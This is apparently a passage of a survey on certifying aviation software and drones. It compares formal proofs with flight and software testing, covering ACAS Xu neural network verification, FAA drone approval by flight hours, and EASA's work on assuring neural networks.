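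In 2015 the team and the developers were discussing how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. They could penalise unproved advice when computing the table, or lower its score during flight. They could also add a runtime monitor, which is a simple, analysable component that checks a complex one during operation and can override it.

Throughout this work, the FAA was leading the design of ACAS X, not ruling on a manufacturer's application. The developers changed the design after seeing a counterexample, which shows that they found the evidence useful, but it did not count as certification credit because it did not exempt anyone from a test.

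### Neural networks in place of the table

The ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks needed less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these prototypes. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

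A ReLU has two cases, each with simple arithmetic. In a tiny example network, one ReLU receives a number x, another receives −x, and the output is the first result minus the second. If x is positive, the ReLUs give x and 0, so the output is x. If x is negative, they give 0 and −x, so the output is again x. If x is zero, the output is zero. These cases prove that the output equals the input for every number. With 300 ReLUs, however, there can be 2^300 combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits.

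Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, avoids examining most of them. It searches for an input that would break the property, using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. It starts with values that may violate the ReLU rule and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only if a ReLU needs repair five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. In a trial on eight simple problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the best general-purpose tool solved three.

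The team then tried ten more realistic properties, which took much longer. These are the seven that the main text of the paper describes:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours, excluding time-outs |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
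| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

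The 35 failures did not lead to repairs. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers reported that this was acceptable. It took human judgement to see that the specification was wrong. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

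These results would have had trouble earning credit under DO-333, which accepts only sound methods. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, and this arithmetic rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that they could not guarantee soundness. They also had not proved that a drone following the advice would avoid a collision, because their proofs covered only individual pieces of advice. They suggested combining their method with Jeannin's safe regions to prove collision avoidance.

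The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard benchmark for verification tools, and a European study used ACAS Xu as a test case. In undated slides titled *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 safety-related properties that researchers had verified on the networks. They then ask whether anyone can verify the safety of a complete network-based system even in principle, since a collision depends on the combined effect of many decisions. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) extends the method behind the 2017 ACAS Xu result to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and cites that result as a sign of the method's potential for real-world networks. Researchers can prove selected properties of small networks like these, but proving that a whole drone will keep clear of other aircraft is a much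 bigger task.

### Choosing a definition by proof

US flight rules require pilots to look out for other aircraft and pass "well clear" of them, but the rules don't give a distance. A drone's computer needs an exact definition. A panel of researchers considered several candidates, at first using experiments and pilots' opinions. NASA's formal methods group then proposed mathematical properties that a definition should have, and used the theorem prover PVS to determine which candidates had them.

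One property was that two aircraft flying straight should count as too close for at most one unbroken period. Under a definition without this property, a drone's alert could stop as if the danger had passed and then start again, even though neither aircraft had changed course. According to slides from NASA, the panel accepted the properties as necessary for any definition, and they helped it discard two of the three proposals. Proof was valuable because it came before the panel had settled on a definition. Tests of finished equipment could have shown that the equipment followed a definition correctly, but not that the definition was poor.

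NASA also wrote DAIDALUS, a software library that helps a drone's remote pilot stay well clear of other aircraft. It predicts when two aircraft will come too close if neither manoeuvres, calculates which ranges of manoeuvre would keep them apart, and sets the alert level. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues specified these algorithms mathematically and verified them in a theorem prover. The Java and C++ programs that implement the algorithms are separate, so the team checked them against the mathematical models and ran them on difficult encounters devised with the US Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The step from proved algorithm to running code therefore relied at least partly on tests.

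RTCA published DO-365, its standard for drone detect-and-avoid systems, in 2017. According to NASA, Appendix G includes DAIDALUS as a reference implementation, a worked example of the behaviour the standard requires.

The proofs did not settle whether the overall concept was safe enough. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) records that committee members had worried about equipment with no separate collision avoidance function, and about whether the well-clear definition was usable. They also regretted having no "formal safety analysis", meaning a systematic study of risk, not a mathematical proof. The FAA set up its own panel to work out when each class of equipment would be sufficient, and uses the panel's analysis to decide what drones must carry.

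### What an applicant has to show

The FAA sets minimum standards for a type of equipment in a technical standard order. New orders for detect-and-avoid systems and the radar that supports them took effect on 26 February 2026, as Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* reported. The orders incorporate recent editions of DO-365 and DO-366, the radar standard.

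Under a draft of the radar order, FAA's *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), a manufacturer must demonstrate that the radar performs as required under the test conditions in DO-366 and works under the specified environmental conditions. It must also send the FAA a report of the functional test results. It must develop the software to DO-178C with its supplements "as applicable", so it could use DO-333 to replace some software tests with proofs. It would have less reason to do so than Airbus had, because an undetected radar failure counts as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and DO-178C requires less testing at that level.

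The radar would still have to pass its performance tests even with a complete proof of the software. A manufacturer would have to apply for a deviation to show compliance another way, and demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. The approval covers only the equipment. Installing it on a particular drone requires a separate approval, for which the FAA can ask for flight tests.

Other standards for this family of equipment also rely on tests:

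- With the 2021 edition of DO-365, RTCA issued files of "truth" tracks and "degraded sensor" tracks. These appear to be test vectors, meaning prepared inputs that let a developer compare how the equipment behaves with perfect and imperfect information.
- The European standard for ACAS Xu sets out bench tests that demonstrate compliance, according to the summary on GlobalSpec.
- For smaller drones, a guide from ASTM, a standards organisation, describes unit tests of hardware and software, followed by tests of the whole system in simulation and in real environments. Applicants may propose another method.

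The orders and standards leave some room for negotiation. RTCA describes compliance with DO-365 as one means of showing that equipment works, and the FAA (2024) was open to applicants proposing a newer edition than the one in its order. For the crewed version of ACAS X, RTCA allows a manufacturer to depart from some technical requirements if it has evidence of equivalent performance. According to undated FAA slides from 2022 or later, the agency had received no applications and approved no equipment under its order for the crewed version.

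Proof has influenced these approvals indirectly. A manufacturer whose equipment follows the well-clear definition benefits from NASA's proofs without having to submit one. The FAA adopted a standard that drew on proofs. It also carried out its own risk analysis and asked manufacturers to test their products against the standard. Unlike the authorities in the Airbus case, it did not have to decide whether a proof could replace a test.

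### Model checking the Rules of the Air

Researchers at the University of Liverpool wanted proof to play a direct part in approving drones. If a drone loses contact with its operator, its software must make decisions that a pilot would otherwise make. In 2014 Matt Webster and colleagues published a study using model checking and simulation to produce certification evidence for such software. They separated the part that makes high-level decisions from the rest of the drone's control system and checked that part against some of the Rules of the Air. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to each turn right, so a matching property would be that the software turns the drone right whenever it registers a head-on approach. As with the robot arm's door sensor, the drone's sensors would need separate evidence.

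Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, argued that this work showed how to establish that the software's decisions match a pilot's, though only "at a basic level". They also saw an advantage over ordinary practice, because a model checker can examine the very software that will make the decisions, whereas highly trained test pilots may not decide as the pilot on a routine flight would.

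Patchett and colleagues proposed to follow the model checking with simulation. Developers would connect the decision software to a simple model of the aircraft and run it through large numbers of situations with varying weather, traffic and sensor quality. They would then use more detailed models to find the limits of safe operation. Patchett and colleagues thought a drone was unlikely ever to be certified on virtual evidence alone. The test team would instead use the simulations to identify the most uncertain or dangerous conditions, so that it did not waste flights on easy ones.

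Patchett and colleagues do not report receiving credit from the UK Civil Aviation Authority for any of this, and in January 2015 the authority had few requirements against which to grant it. Drone designers wanted clear rules before they built anything, while regulators wanted a drone to examine before they could judge what was certifiable. The rule that limits how often dangerous failures may occur still had no final version for drones. The three researchers expected formal verification to become necessary, but wrote that fitting it into the compliance process was still a problem.

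## Small drones approved by flight hours

For small delivery drones, the FAA made flight testing its main evidence of safety and turned down requests to add the kind of software assurance it expects for airliners. An applicant flies the finished drone for a required number of hours without a serious failure, then deliberately makes parts of it fail to see how it responds. The Matternet M2 was the first drone approved this way, in September 2022.

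### What the applicant has to show

Most of the FAA's design rules assume a pilot on board. For an aircraft that doesn't fit them, the agency can write separate criteria and certify the design as a "special class". It used this power to create the durability and reliability process, which the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes as the first of its kind in the world. The process is only for low-risk drones. A standard practice from ASTM (2020) defines "low-risk" partly by a kinetic energy limit that the FAA sets in a separate paper.

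The FAA proposed criteria for the M2 in the Federal Register (2020). The M2 has four rotors, weighs up to 29 pounds with its cargo, cruises at 45 miles per hour and flies no higher than 400 feet. One pilot may supervise up to 20 of them. Manufacturers of crewed aircraft must verify their designs component by component. The FAA reasoned that for an aircraft this small and simple, testing the reliability of the whole aircraft and applying a short list of design criteria would achieve the same safety objective.

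In the main test, the drone flies repeatedly in conditions like those it will meet in service. The applicant must cover 13 listed factors and their worst combinations, including wind, weight, temperature and the number of drones per pilot. No flight may end in a loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone. The test must not depend on exceptional piloting. Once a drone has started the test, the applicant must report every flight it makes and cannot leave out the bad ones.

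The number of hours depends on the danger to people below. The FAA first proposed to set it by population density, and its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for a similar drone, the Flirtey F4.5, explains why it changed its mind. A delivery route through a dense city might follow a park with few people in it, while an industrial district with almost no residents might be crowded during working hours. The FAA now considers the environment where the applicant plans to operate, and requires fewer hours for farm work than for urban deliveries.

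Suppose a drone may hit no more than one person per million flight hours (all the figures in this example are invented). If one crash in 100 over a suburb hits somebody, the drone may crash at most once in 10,000 hours, and by the 3/n rule it would take 30,000 failure-free hours to support that rate. If one crash in 10,000 over farmland hits somebody, the drone may crash once in 100 hours, and 300 failure-free hours would be enough. A member of the public asked whether the real tests served such a numerical safety target. The FAA replied that applicants demonstrate reliability by accumulating successful hours, and it did not name a target. It agrees on the detailed method with each applicant separately.

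The applicant must also test probable failures, including those of the motors, the radio link and GPS. The applicant runs each test at the most critical moment of flight, with the maximum number of drones per pilot, and the drone must stay under control and inside its area. For parts that cannot fail safely, such as the main spar of an aeroplane's wing (the FAA's example), the applicant sets inspection intervals or replacement dates instead.

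The software criterion requires applicants to "verify by test all software that may impact the safe operation of the UAS" (unmanned aircraft system), track changes to the software, and record defects. The final Flirtey criteria keep the words "by test", so on a plain reading, an applicant who proved its flight software correct would still have to test it.

### Requests for stronger software evidence

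Fourteen organisations and individuals commented on the Flirtey criteria. Several wanted more evidence about software or system design, and the FAA answered each request:

| Who asked | What they wanted | The FAA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Air Line Pilots Association | Some use of software engineering principles | Software tests and the flight tests together will demonstrate an acceptable level of assurance |
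| EASA | Correctly implemented system requirements, or a structured development process, for critical software | This is more detailed than the FAA intended, because it evaluates the drone as a whole |
| Two individuals | DO-178C for critical software | The FAA may accept DO-178C among other options but will not require it |
| Air Line Pilots Association | The system safety standard for airliners | This would be inappropriate for a smaller and less complex aircraft |
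| An individual | Fewer test hours for applicants who submit a reliability analysis | The FAA does not intend analysis to be part of this process |

None of the software comments asked about formal verification. The answer about DO-178C may leave room for it, since a developer who chose that standard could also use DO-333. But in the last answer in the table, the FAA refused in principle to let analysis reduce the hours of flight testing, which is the opposite of what Airbus obtained. The FAA did accept that applicants might need some analysis to decide which failures to test.

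A good argument for testing the whole drone is that a flight test can reveal flawed requirements and mismatches between components, which caused most of the serious spacecraft faults that Lutz studied. Careful coding or a proof about one function may miss both. The same flight test also applies to any kind of software, so a manufacturer can repeat it after replacing a hand-written landing routine with a neural network.

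However, flight testing can only reveal faults in code that runs during the flights. EASA noted that emergency recovery systems do not deploy in a successful flight, and asked how applicants would show that they work. The FAA answered that equipment not needed for normal operation does not require an evaluation of its function. The flights only have to show that it doesn't interfere with the drone's operation, so a drone could complete thousands of them without revealing a faulty parachute trigger.

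### What Matternet's flights can support

Matternet applied for the M2's certificate in May 2018. Matternet (2020) announced in May 2020 that the FAA had cleared the drone to start durability and reliability testing, six months before the agency published the proposed criteria for comment. The FAA later issued final criteria for the M2, and it announced the certificate on 7 September 2022. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the agency considered the drone safe and reliable. The M2 was already carrying medical supplies in North Carolina and Florida for the delivery company UPS, under an exemption that was due to end a year later. According to Aerospace America's *Matternet manufactures M2 drone for deliveries in health care, other industries*, the certificate let Matternet's partners fly without that exemption if they held an air carrier's certificate.

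Matternet's announcement (2022) describes tests over "thousands of flights" but does not give a total in hours. The failure rate that the tests can support is therefore uncertain, but the 3/n rule also works for flights. If no flight had a serious failure, 2,000 flights would support a claim of at most one failure in about 670 flights, and 10,000 would support one in about 3,300. If there were 5,000 such flights of 15 minutes each, they would total 1,250 hours, enough to rule out a rate above about one failure in 420 hours with 95% confidence.

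The one-in-a-billion target for airliner systems is more than two million times stricter. The comparison is a little unfair, because a catastrophic airliner failure can kill hundreds of people, while most small drone crashes would hurt nobody. The drone figure is also an upper limit, so the M2's true failure rate may be much lower. But the announcement overstates the evidence when it describes the evaluation as proof of the drone's safety and reliability. By then, Matternet's technology had made more than 20,000 commercial flights. Five thousand test flights without a failure could not have ruled out a rate of 12 failures per 20,000 flights.

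Repeated attempts would weaken the evidence further. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA to let applicants continue the count after a failure if they could find the cause and show that they had fixed it. The FAA insisted that no percentage of failures was acceptable. But a manufacturer that kept restarting with an unchanged drone whose failure rate was exactly at the 3/n limit would have a 5% chance of passing each time, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The requirement to report every flight therefore matters, because it lets the FAA see whether a clean run followed a repair or just better luck.

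### Low harm, rare events and new software

The strongest reason for accepting such modest evidence is that a small drone can do only limited harm. At full weight and cruising speed, the M2 has about 2,600 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what it would gain by falling 20 metres. That is enough to kill someone, but nobody is on board, and the operator can choose routes with few people below. Requiring three billion hours of testing would be unreasonable for a drone that carries blood samples across a hospital campus. If the FAA had required the same documentation as for an airliner, small companies might never have applied.

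This argument is weaker for a collision with a crewed aircraft, where a small drone could cause many deaths. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to make collision avoidance equipment compulsory. The FAA left it optional because there are other ways to reduce the risk, such as limits on where the drone flies. It did require applicants to demonstrate that the pilot can re-route the drone in flight. Applicants who install collision avoidance equipment must show in tests that it works.

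A second weakness is that flight tests can miss rare combinations of events. If each of the 13 test factors had only two settings, there would be 8,192 combinations, too many for a few thousand flights to cover. The applicant is supposed to include the worst combinations, but choosing them takes an understanding of how the drone works, which flight hours alone do not provide. A fault that appears once in 10,000 flights would probably not show up in 2,000 test flights, but a large fleet would encounter it often. At one failure per 2,000 hours, a thousand drones each flying five hours a day would have two or three failures a day.

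A fleet that size would also produce 5,000 flight hours of evidence a day, probably more than the entire original test. The regulator could therefore approve a small number of drones over sparsely populated areas first, and allow more as flight hours accumulate. People on the ground would bear the risk during this period, and unreported failures would make the drones look safer than they are.

Once whole-aircraft testing begins, any change to the drone, including a software update, casts doubt on the hours already flown. Before the test begins, this approach suits a company that changes its design often during development, because the company doesn't have to keep a complete set of documents up to date for every component. EASA told the FAA that long flight tests would discourage changes. The FAA replied that the ordinary rules for changing a certified design applied, and that it was developing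 procedures for drones approved by this route.

In November 2023, Matternet announced that the FAA had approved the first amendment to its M2 certificate, covering improvements to hardware and software. A drone's design can therefore change after certification, but someone has to judge how much of the old flight record applies to the new version. More flights cannot settle that unless the manufacturer repeats the whole test. Otherwise, someone has to analyze what the change could affect, which is the sort of evidence the FAA had tried to do without. Airbus could rerun its unit proofs automatically after a change, while a drone manufacturer with only flight hours would have to fly the tests again.

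### Keeping the drone inside its area

Keeping a drone within its boundaries deserves stronger evidence than its other functions, because most other failures do little damage if the drone reliably stays over an area with few people. The FAA's criteria don't require a geofence, which is software that stops a drone from crossing a set boundary. The pilots' association and one individual asked the agency to require one, and it replied that a geofence is only one way of containing a flight. An applicant who wants credit for a geofence has to demonstrate by test that it works "in all operating conditions". Formal proof suits a claim about all conditions better than testing does, at least within a model.

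European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. SORA leads to permission for a particular operation instead of a certificate for a design. The FAA gave this difference as its reason for not comparing the two approaches when EASA raised the subject. The operator first estimates the risk of meeting other aircraft and the risk to people on the ground, which depends on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The operator can then lower the ground risk, for example by flying when fewer people are about. The remaining risk determines how strong the evidence must be for each of SORA's safety objectives.

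SORA treats containment separately, because a drone that is safe over fields may not be safe over the football stadium next to them. In the 2019 edition, whose containment levels a 2024 revision reorganised, the basic requirement is that no probable failure should take the drone outside its operating area. Where the neighbouring area is much more dangerous, the operator has to meet three stricter conditions:

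- The chance of leaving the operating area must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour.
- No single failure may take the drone beyond the safety buffer around that area.
- If an error in some piece of software could directly take the drone beyond the buffer, the developer must have written that software to a standard or method that the authority considers adequate.

Supporting the first condition by testing alone would take 30,000 failure-free hours, so an operator has good reason to use analysis as well, which SORA allows. The third condition requires evidence about how the software was developed, as EASA had wanted for the Flirtey drone, but only for software that could cause an escape. The developer doesn't have to provide this evidence for the camera or the delivery winch. This seems a better compromise than full airliner assurance or flight hours alone, because the effort goes to the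 function on which the low-risk argument depends.

NASA's Safeguard shows what such a function could look like. It is a runtime monitor in a small unit on the drone, separate from the autopilot. Before the flight, the operator loads the boundaries of the areas the drone must stay inside or keep out of. Safeguard tracks the drone's position, predicts whether it is about to cross a boundary, and can end the flight if the autopilot does not turn back in time. NASA's researchers used formal methods to analyse the boundary calculations, which was feasible because the unit does so little. The autopilot can be large, unproved and frequently updated without invalidating this analysis, as long as the monitor and its connection to the motors do not change.

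The monitor has to predict the drone's fall and cut the power before the drone reaches the boundary. A drone that loses power at 400 feet while flying at 45 miles per hour takes about five seconds to fall and travels about 100 metres forward in that time, ignoring air resistance and wind. A proof can confirm that the monitor always cuts the power early enough for a given model of the fall, provided that its position data are accurate. Tests have to show that the model fits the real drone, that the position sensors work and that the motors stop. Safeguard is a research system, and the FAA's criteria do not require anything like it.

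### From certificates to declared compliance

The FAA has since proposed to stop issuing individual certificates for most drones of this kind. Its proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would set general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. A manufacturer would declare that its drone complies with industry standards the FAA has accepted. In return it would receive an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a traditional certificate, as Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains. The design would still have to address software and hardware reliability, according to a summary by Autonomy Global (2025).

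Under this system, much of the decision about software evidence would move from the FAA's talks with each applicant to the committees that write the standards. A committee could allow proof as one way to meet a requirement, as DO-333 does for airliners, or it could require only flight hours. The FAA would then decide whether to accept the standard. Manufacturers would gain a predictable process, but the FAA would have fewer chances to question the evidence for a particular drone before it flies.

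Most of the public argument has been about whether crewed aircraft should have to give way to drones. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield in some circumstances, with exceptions such as near airports. DroneXL (2026) calls this the most contested provision and blames it for the delay. The FAA asked for more comments on it in January 2026. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

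An executive order of June 2025 had set an earlier deadline for the final rule, which DroneXL gives as 1 February 2026 and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) as 2 April. The FAA missed both dates. It sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, but the contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). On 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline set by Congress, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still going on. Manufacturers therefore do not yet know what the final rule will say about software or which software standards the FAA will accept.

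## Europe's aviation agency and proofs about neural networks

A manufacturer can fly a small drone for thousands of hours, even if a neural network steers it, but no flight test could demonstrate the failure rates that airliner systems must meet. Putting a trained network in an airliner therefore requires other evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what that evidence might be since 2020, and its 2023 report with the supplier Collins Aerospace named formal methods as a possible part of it. Airbus obtained certification credit for unit proof, but no authority has publicly reported giving such credit for a proof about a neural network.

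### Why the older objectives do not fit

Under DO-178C, engineers trace each piece of code back to a detailed requirement. They can state a program's overall aim, such as spotting other aircraft in a camera image, but nobody can write the detailed requirements for that task in terms of pixels, so they train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these weights, which leaves little to trace between a requirement and the code.

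Structural coverage also stops being useful. In ordinary code, it reveals gaps in the tests or requirements. In a neural network, every input passes through all the layers and exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can therefore give 100% coverage, so the engineer learns almost nothing from it.

Both objectives address unintended behaviour, which is easy to miss in a neural network. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures showed the Robinson R66, a helicopter with a roughly cone-shaped rotor pylon, and a reviewer could have read the whole program without finding a mistake.

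### Assurance of the learning

EASA first addressed the question in a joint project with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing an autonomous autopilot. In their 2020 report, the partners proposed a W-shaped development process, and EASA called it a first major step in defining "learning assurance". The agency uses this term for planned, systematic work to show that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new and disturbed inputs well enough.

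Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up from tests of small units to tests of the whole system. The W adds a second V for the learning. For the network that spots aircraft, the extra work would go roughly like this:

- Engineers define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the network has to work. It might cover daylight and aircraft between 200 metres and 2 kilometres away (invented figures).
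- They collect and label pictures, check that these represent the whole domain, and keep some back for testing.
- They train the network and verify it on the pictures they kept back.
- They convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
- They verify the converted network and install it in the larger system, where the ordinary tests resume.

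The conversion matters for proof as well as for testing. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, and a property proved about the original network may not hold for the rounded one. Airbus faced a similar gap between source code and compiled code.

A second, ten-month project with Daedalean covered the conversion and installation steps, how to explain a network's outputs to people, and how to include a network in the safety assessment of a whole system. EASA (2021) used findings from both projects in its first draft guidance. The public extract of the second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), lists six EASA staff among its thirteen authors, but the report is joint research and did not approve any product.

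The guidance sets objectives and leaves the choice of tools to the applicant. Several objectives concern how a network behaves on inputs outside its training data. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, separates three cases. Generalisation concerns new inputs that lie between the training examples, stability concerns small disturbances around an example, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the design domain. Testers can only sample such inputs, so proof was an obvious way to try to meet these objectives.

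### ForMuLA: proofs about a bearing's remaining life

EASA and Collins Aerospace explored that opening in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) and published the report in April 2023. Their example was a network that estimates how much useful life remains in mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. Collins also submitted three versions of the network, of varying complexity, as test problems for a contest for verification tools, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

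*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) describes how the Collins team set up such proofs. The team first rewrote the requirements as mathematical properties. Suppose the network f receives a set of vibration readings x₀ and estimates 400 hours of remaining life (the figures are invented). A stability property could be that |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ 10 hours for every x in which each reading is within 2% of its value in x₀. If this property holds, sensor errors of up to 2% cannot change the estimate by more than 10 hours.

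The team also formalised requirements for monotonic behaviour. An example would be that the estimate should never rise as the vibration gets worse. Such requirements are valuable because an engineer who understands bearings can write them without knowing the right answer for any particular input.

The requirements apply to all inputs, but existing tools could not efficiently check them over the whole input space at once. Kirov and colleagues therefore replaced each general property with a set of local ones, each covering the neighbourhood of one point in the test data. They wrote these as linear constraints and gave them to a verification tool.

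Their method had two steps. One was abstract interpretation, which Dassault had tried on its flight-control software and which here gives a range for the network's output. For example, a tiny network might have two units. One computes the reading minus 1, the other computes 5 minus the reading, and the output, in hours, is 100 times their sum. For any reading from 1 to 5, the output is exactly 400. If the reading is between 2.9 and 3.1, each unit is between 1.9 and 2.1. A simple tool that adds those ranges separately gives an output range of 380 to 420. That is enough to prove that the output stays within 20 hours of 400, but not that it stays within 10, although this is also true.

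The other step was falsification, in which a program runs the network on many inputs to look for a real violation. A violation shows that the property is false. If the program finds none and the calculated range is too wide, the property is neither proved nor disproved. Combining the steps settles more cases than either could alone and avoids the long search an exact method would need.

Kirov and colleagues concluded from their numerical results that the approach was applicable. EASA went further in its summary of ForMuLA, calling the demonstrations concrete evidence that formal methods, with supporting statistics, can help verify data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The agency also warned that the tools needed further development, especially to handle larger networks, before developers could use them on machine learning applications.

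The project matched these techniques to objectives in EASA's draft guidance. According to the EASA announcement, it identified some formal approaches as "efficient means of compliance" for certification objectives, with a focus on stability and robustness. Cofer, who worked at Collins, more cautiously called them "anticipated means of compliance", meaning that EASA expects to be able to accept such evidence. The report recommends no particular tool, and the project's test case, a maintenance estimate, was undemanding. Collins had a commercial interest in the outcome, since one of its stated goals was to position itself as a technology leader in this area.

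Collins's work on a Boeing collision avoidance network better shows what these tools can find. Cofer and two colleagues analysed the network with a tool called Marabou. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A designer can act on such a counterexample even if a regulator gives no credit for the proofs.

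### What a local proof leaves open

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input cannot change the output by more than a set amount. A developer may have thousands of these proofs and still know little about how the network behaves on the inputs in between. Suppose each input consists of five numbers, and each proof covers a tenth of the range of every number. One proof then covers a hundred-thousandth of the space, and 1,000 proofs cover at most 1%. With 20 numbers, a million proofs cover at most one part in 100 trillion.

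Those fractions are somewhat misleading because real inputs cluster together. Proofs around recorded data probably cover a much larger share of the inputs the network will receive in service. Estimating that share is a statistical problem, and it depends on whether the recorded data represent real use. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to calculate how well their local properties stand in for the general ones.

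A locally robust network can also be wrong. A network that outputs "400 hours" for every input is perfectly stable. The network that misclassified the cone as a helicopter passes a robustness check around that picture if its output stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. The proof has to be combined with evidence, usually from tests, that the output at the centre of each neighbourhood is correct.

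A proof also covers only the size and kind of disturbance it specifies, so a proof about small pixel changes does not cover drizzle. It is easy to describe mathematically every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 1%, but much harder to describe every picture of the same aircraft in drizzle. This is less of a problem for a network with a few numerical inputs, because an engineer's description of a disturbance, such as a 2% sensor error, can be given to the proof tool almost unchanged.

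Local results can sometimes be combined into a general one. Suppose the bearing network is within 5 hours of the truth at every test point, and no possible input is more than half a unit from a test point. If neither the network's estimate nor the bearing's true life can change by more than 10 hours per unit, the error anywhere is at most 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 hours. Proof tools can bound how steeply the network's output changes, but someone has to justify the assumed limit on how fast the bearing's true life changes. The test points must also cover the whole input space, and a grid with ten values for each input needs 100,000 points for five inputs and 10²⁰ for 20. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a later Collins method for bounding the error on new data with mathematical guarantees instead of statistical confidence.

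Computers round numbers when they run a network, so it can be unclear what counts as a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the contest's earlier rules allowed small numerical discrepancies, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing near misses to overturn a proof, but they acknowledged that borderline cases may still depend on how a particular computer runs the network. An applicant who wanted credit for a proof would have to resolve such cases for the aircraft's own computer, since DO-333 accepts only sound methods.

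### MLEAP: where the tools stopped scaling

A larger EASA study, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), was already under way when the ForMuLA report came out. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the study from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget of about €1.5 million. EASA planned to use ForMuLA's results in the part on robustness. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues present the findings in *MLEAP* as the consortium's opinion, which does not bind EASA.

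The consortium worked on neural networks for three aviation uses. One transcribed air traffic controllers' speech in several accents, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong. Another looked for dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was meant to completely reproduce the lookup table of ACAS Xu, the drone collision avoidance system.

Galibert and colleagues questioned how useful a figure like 95% is without knowing how the errors in the other 5% are distributed. A second inspection will probably catch most of the errors if they are scattered at random, but if they all involve, for example, lightning damage near a rivet, the network could miss the same damage every time.

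#### Bounds on performance with new data

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data it learned from. EASA's objectives ask applicants to quantify this. A textbook bound shows why it is difficult for large networks. If each of W weights takes 8 bits, training can produce at most 2^(8W) different networks. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new data exceeds the rate on n training examples by at most

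√((8W × ln 2 + 3) / 2n).

For 1,000 weights and a million examples, the formula gives about 5 percentage points. For a million weights, it gives 167 points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same conditions as real use.

MLEAP tried several published bounds, with similar results. The bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep ones. Galibert and colleagues also warned that some measures of this kind get worse as actual performance on new data improves.

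#### Robustness

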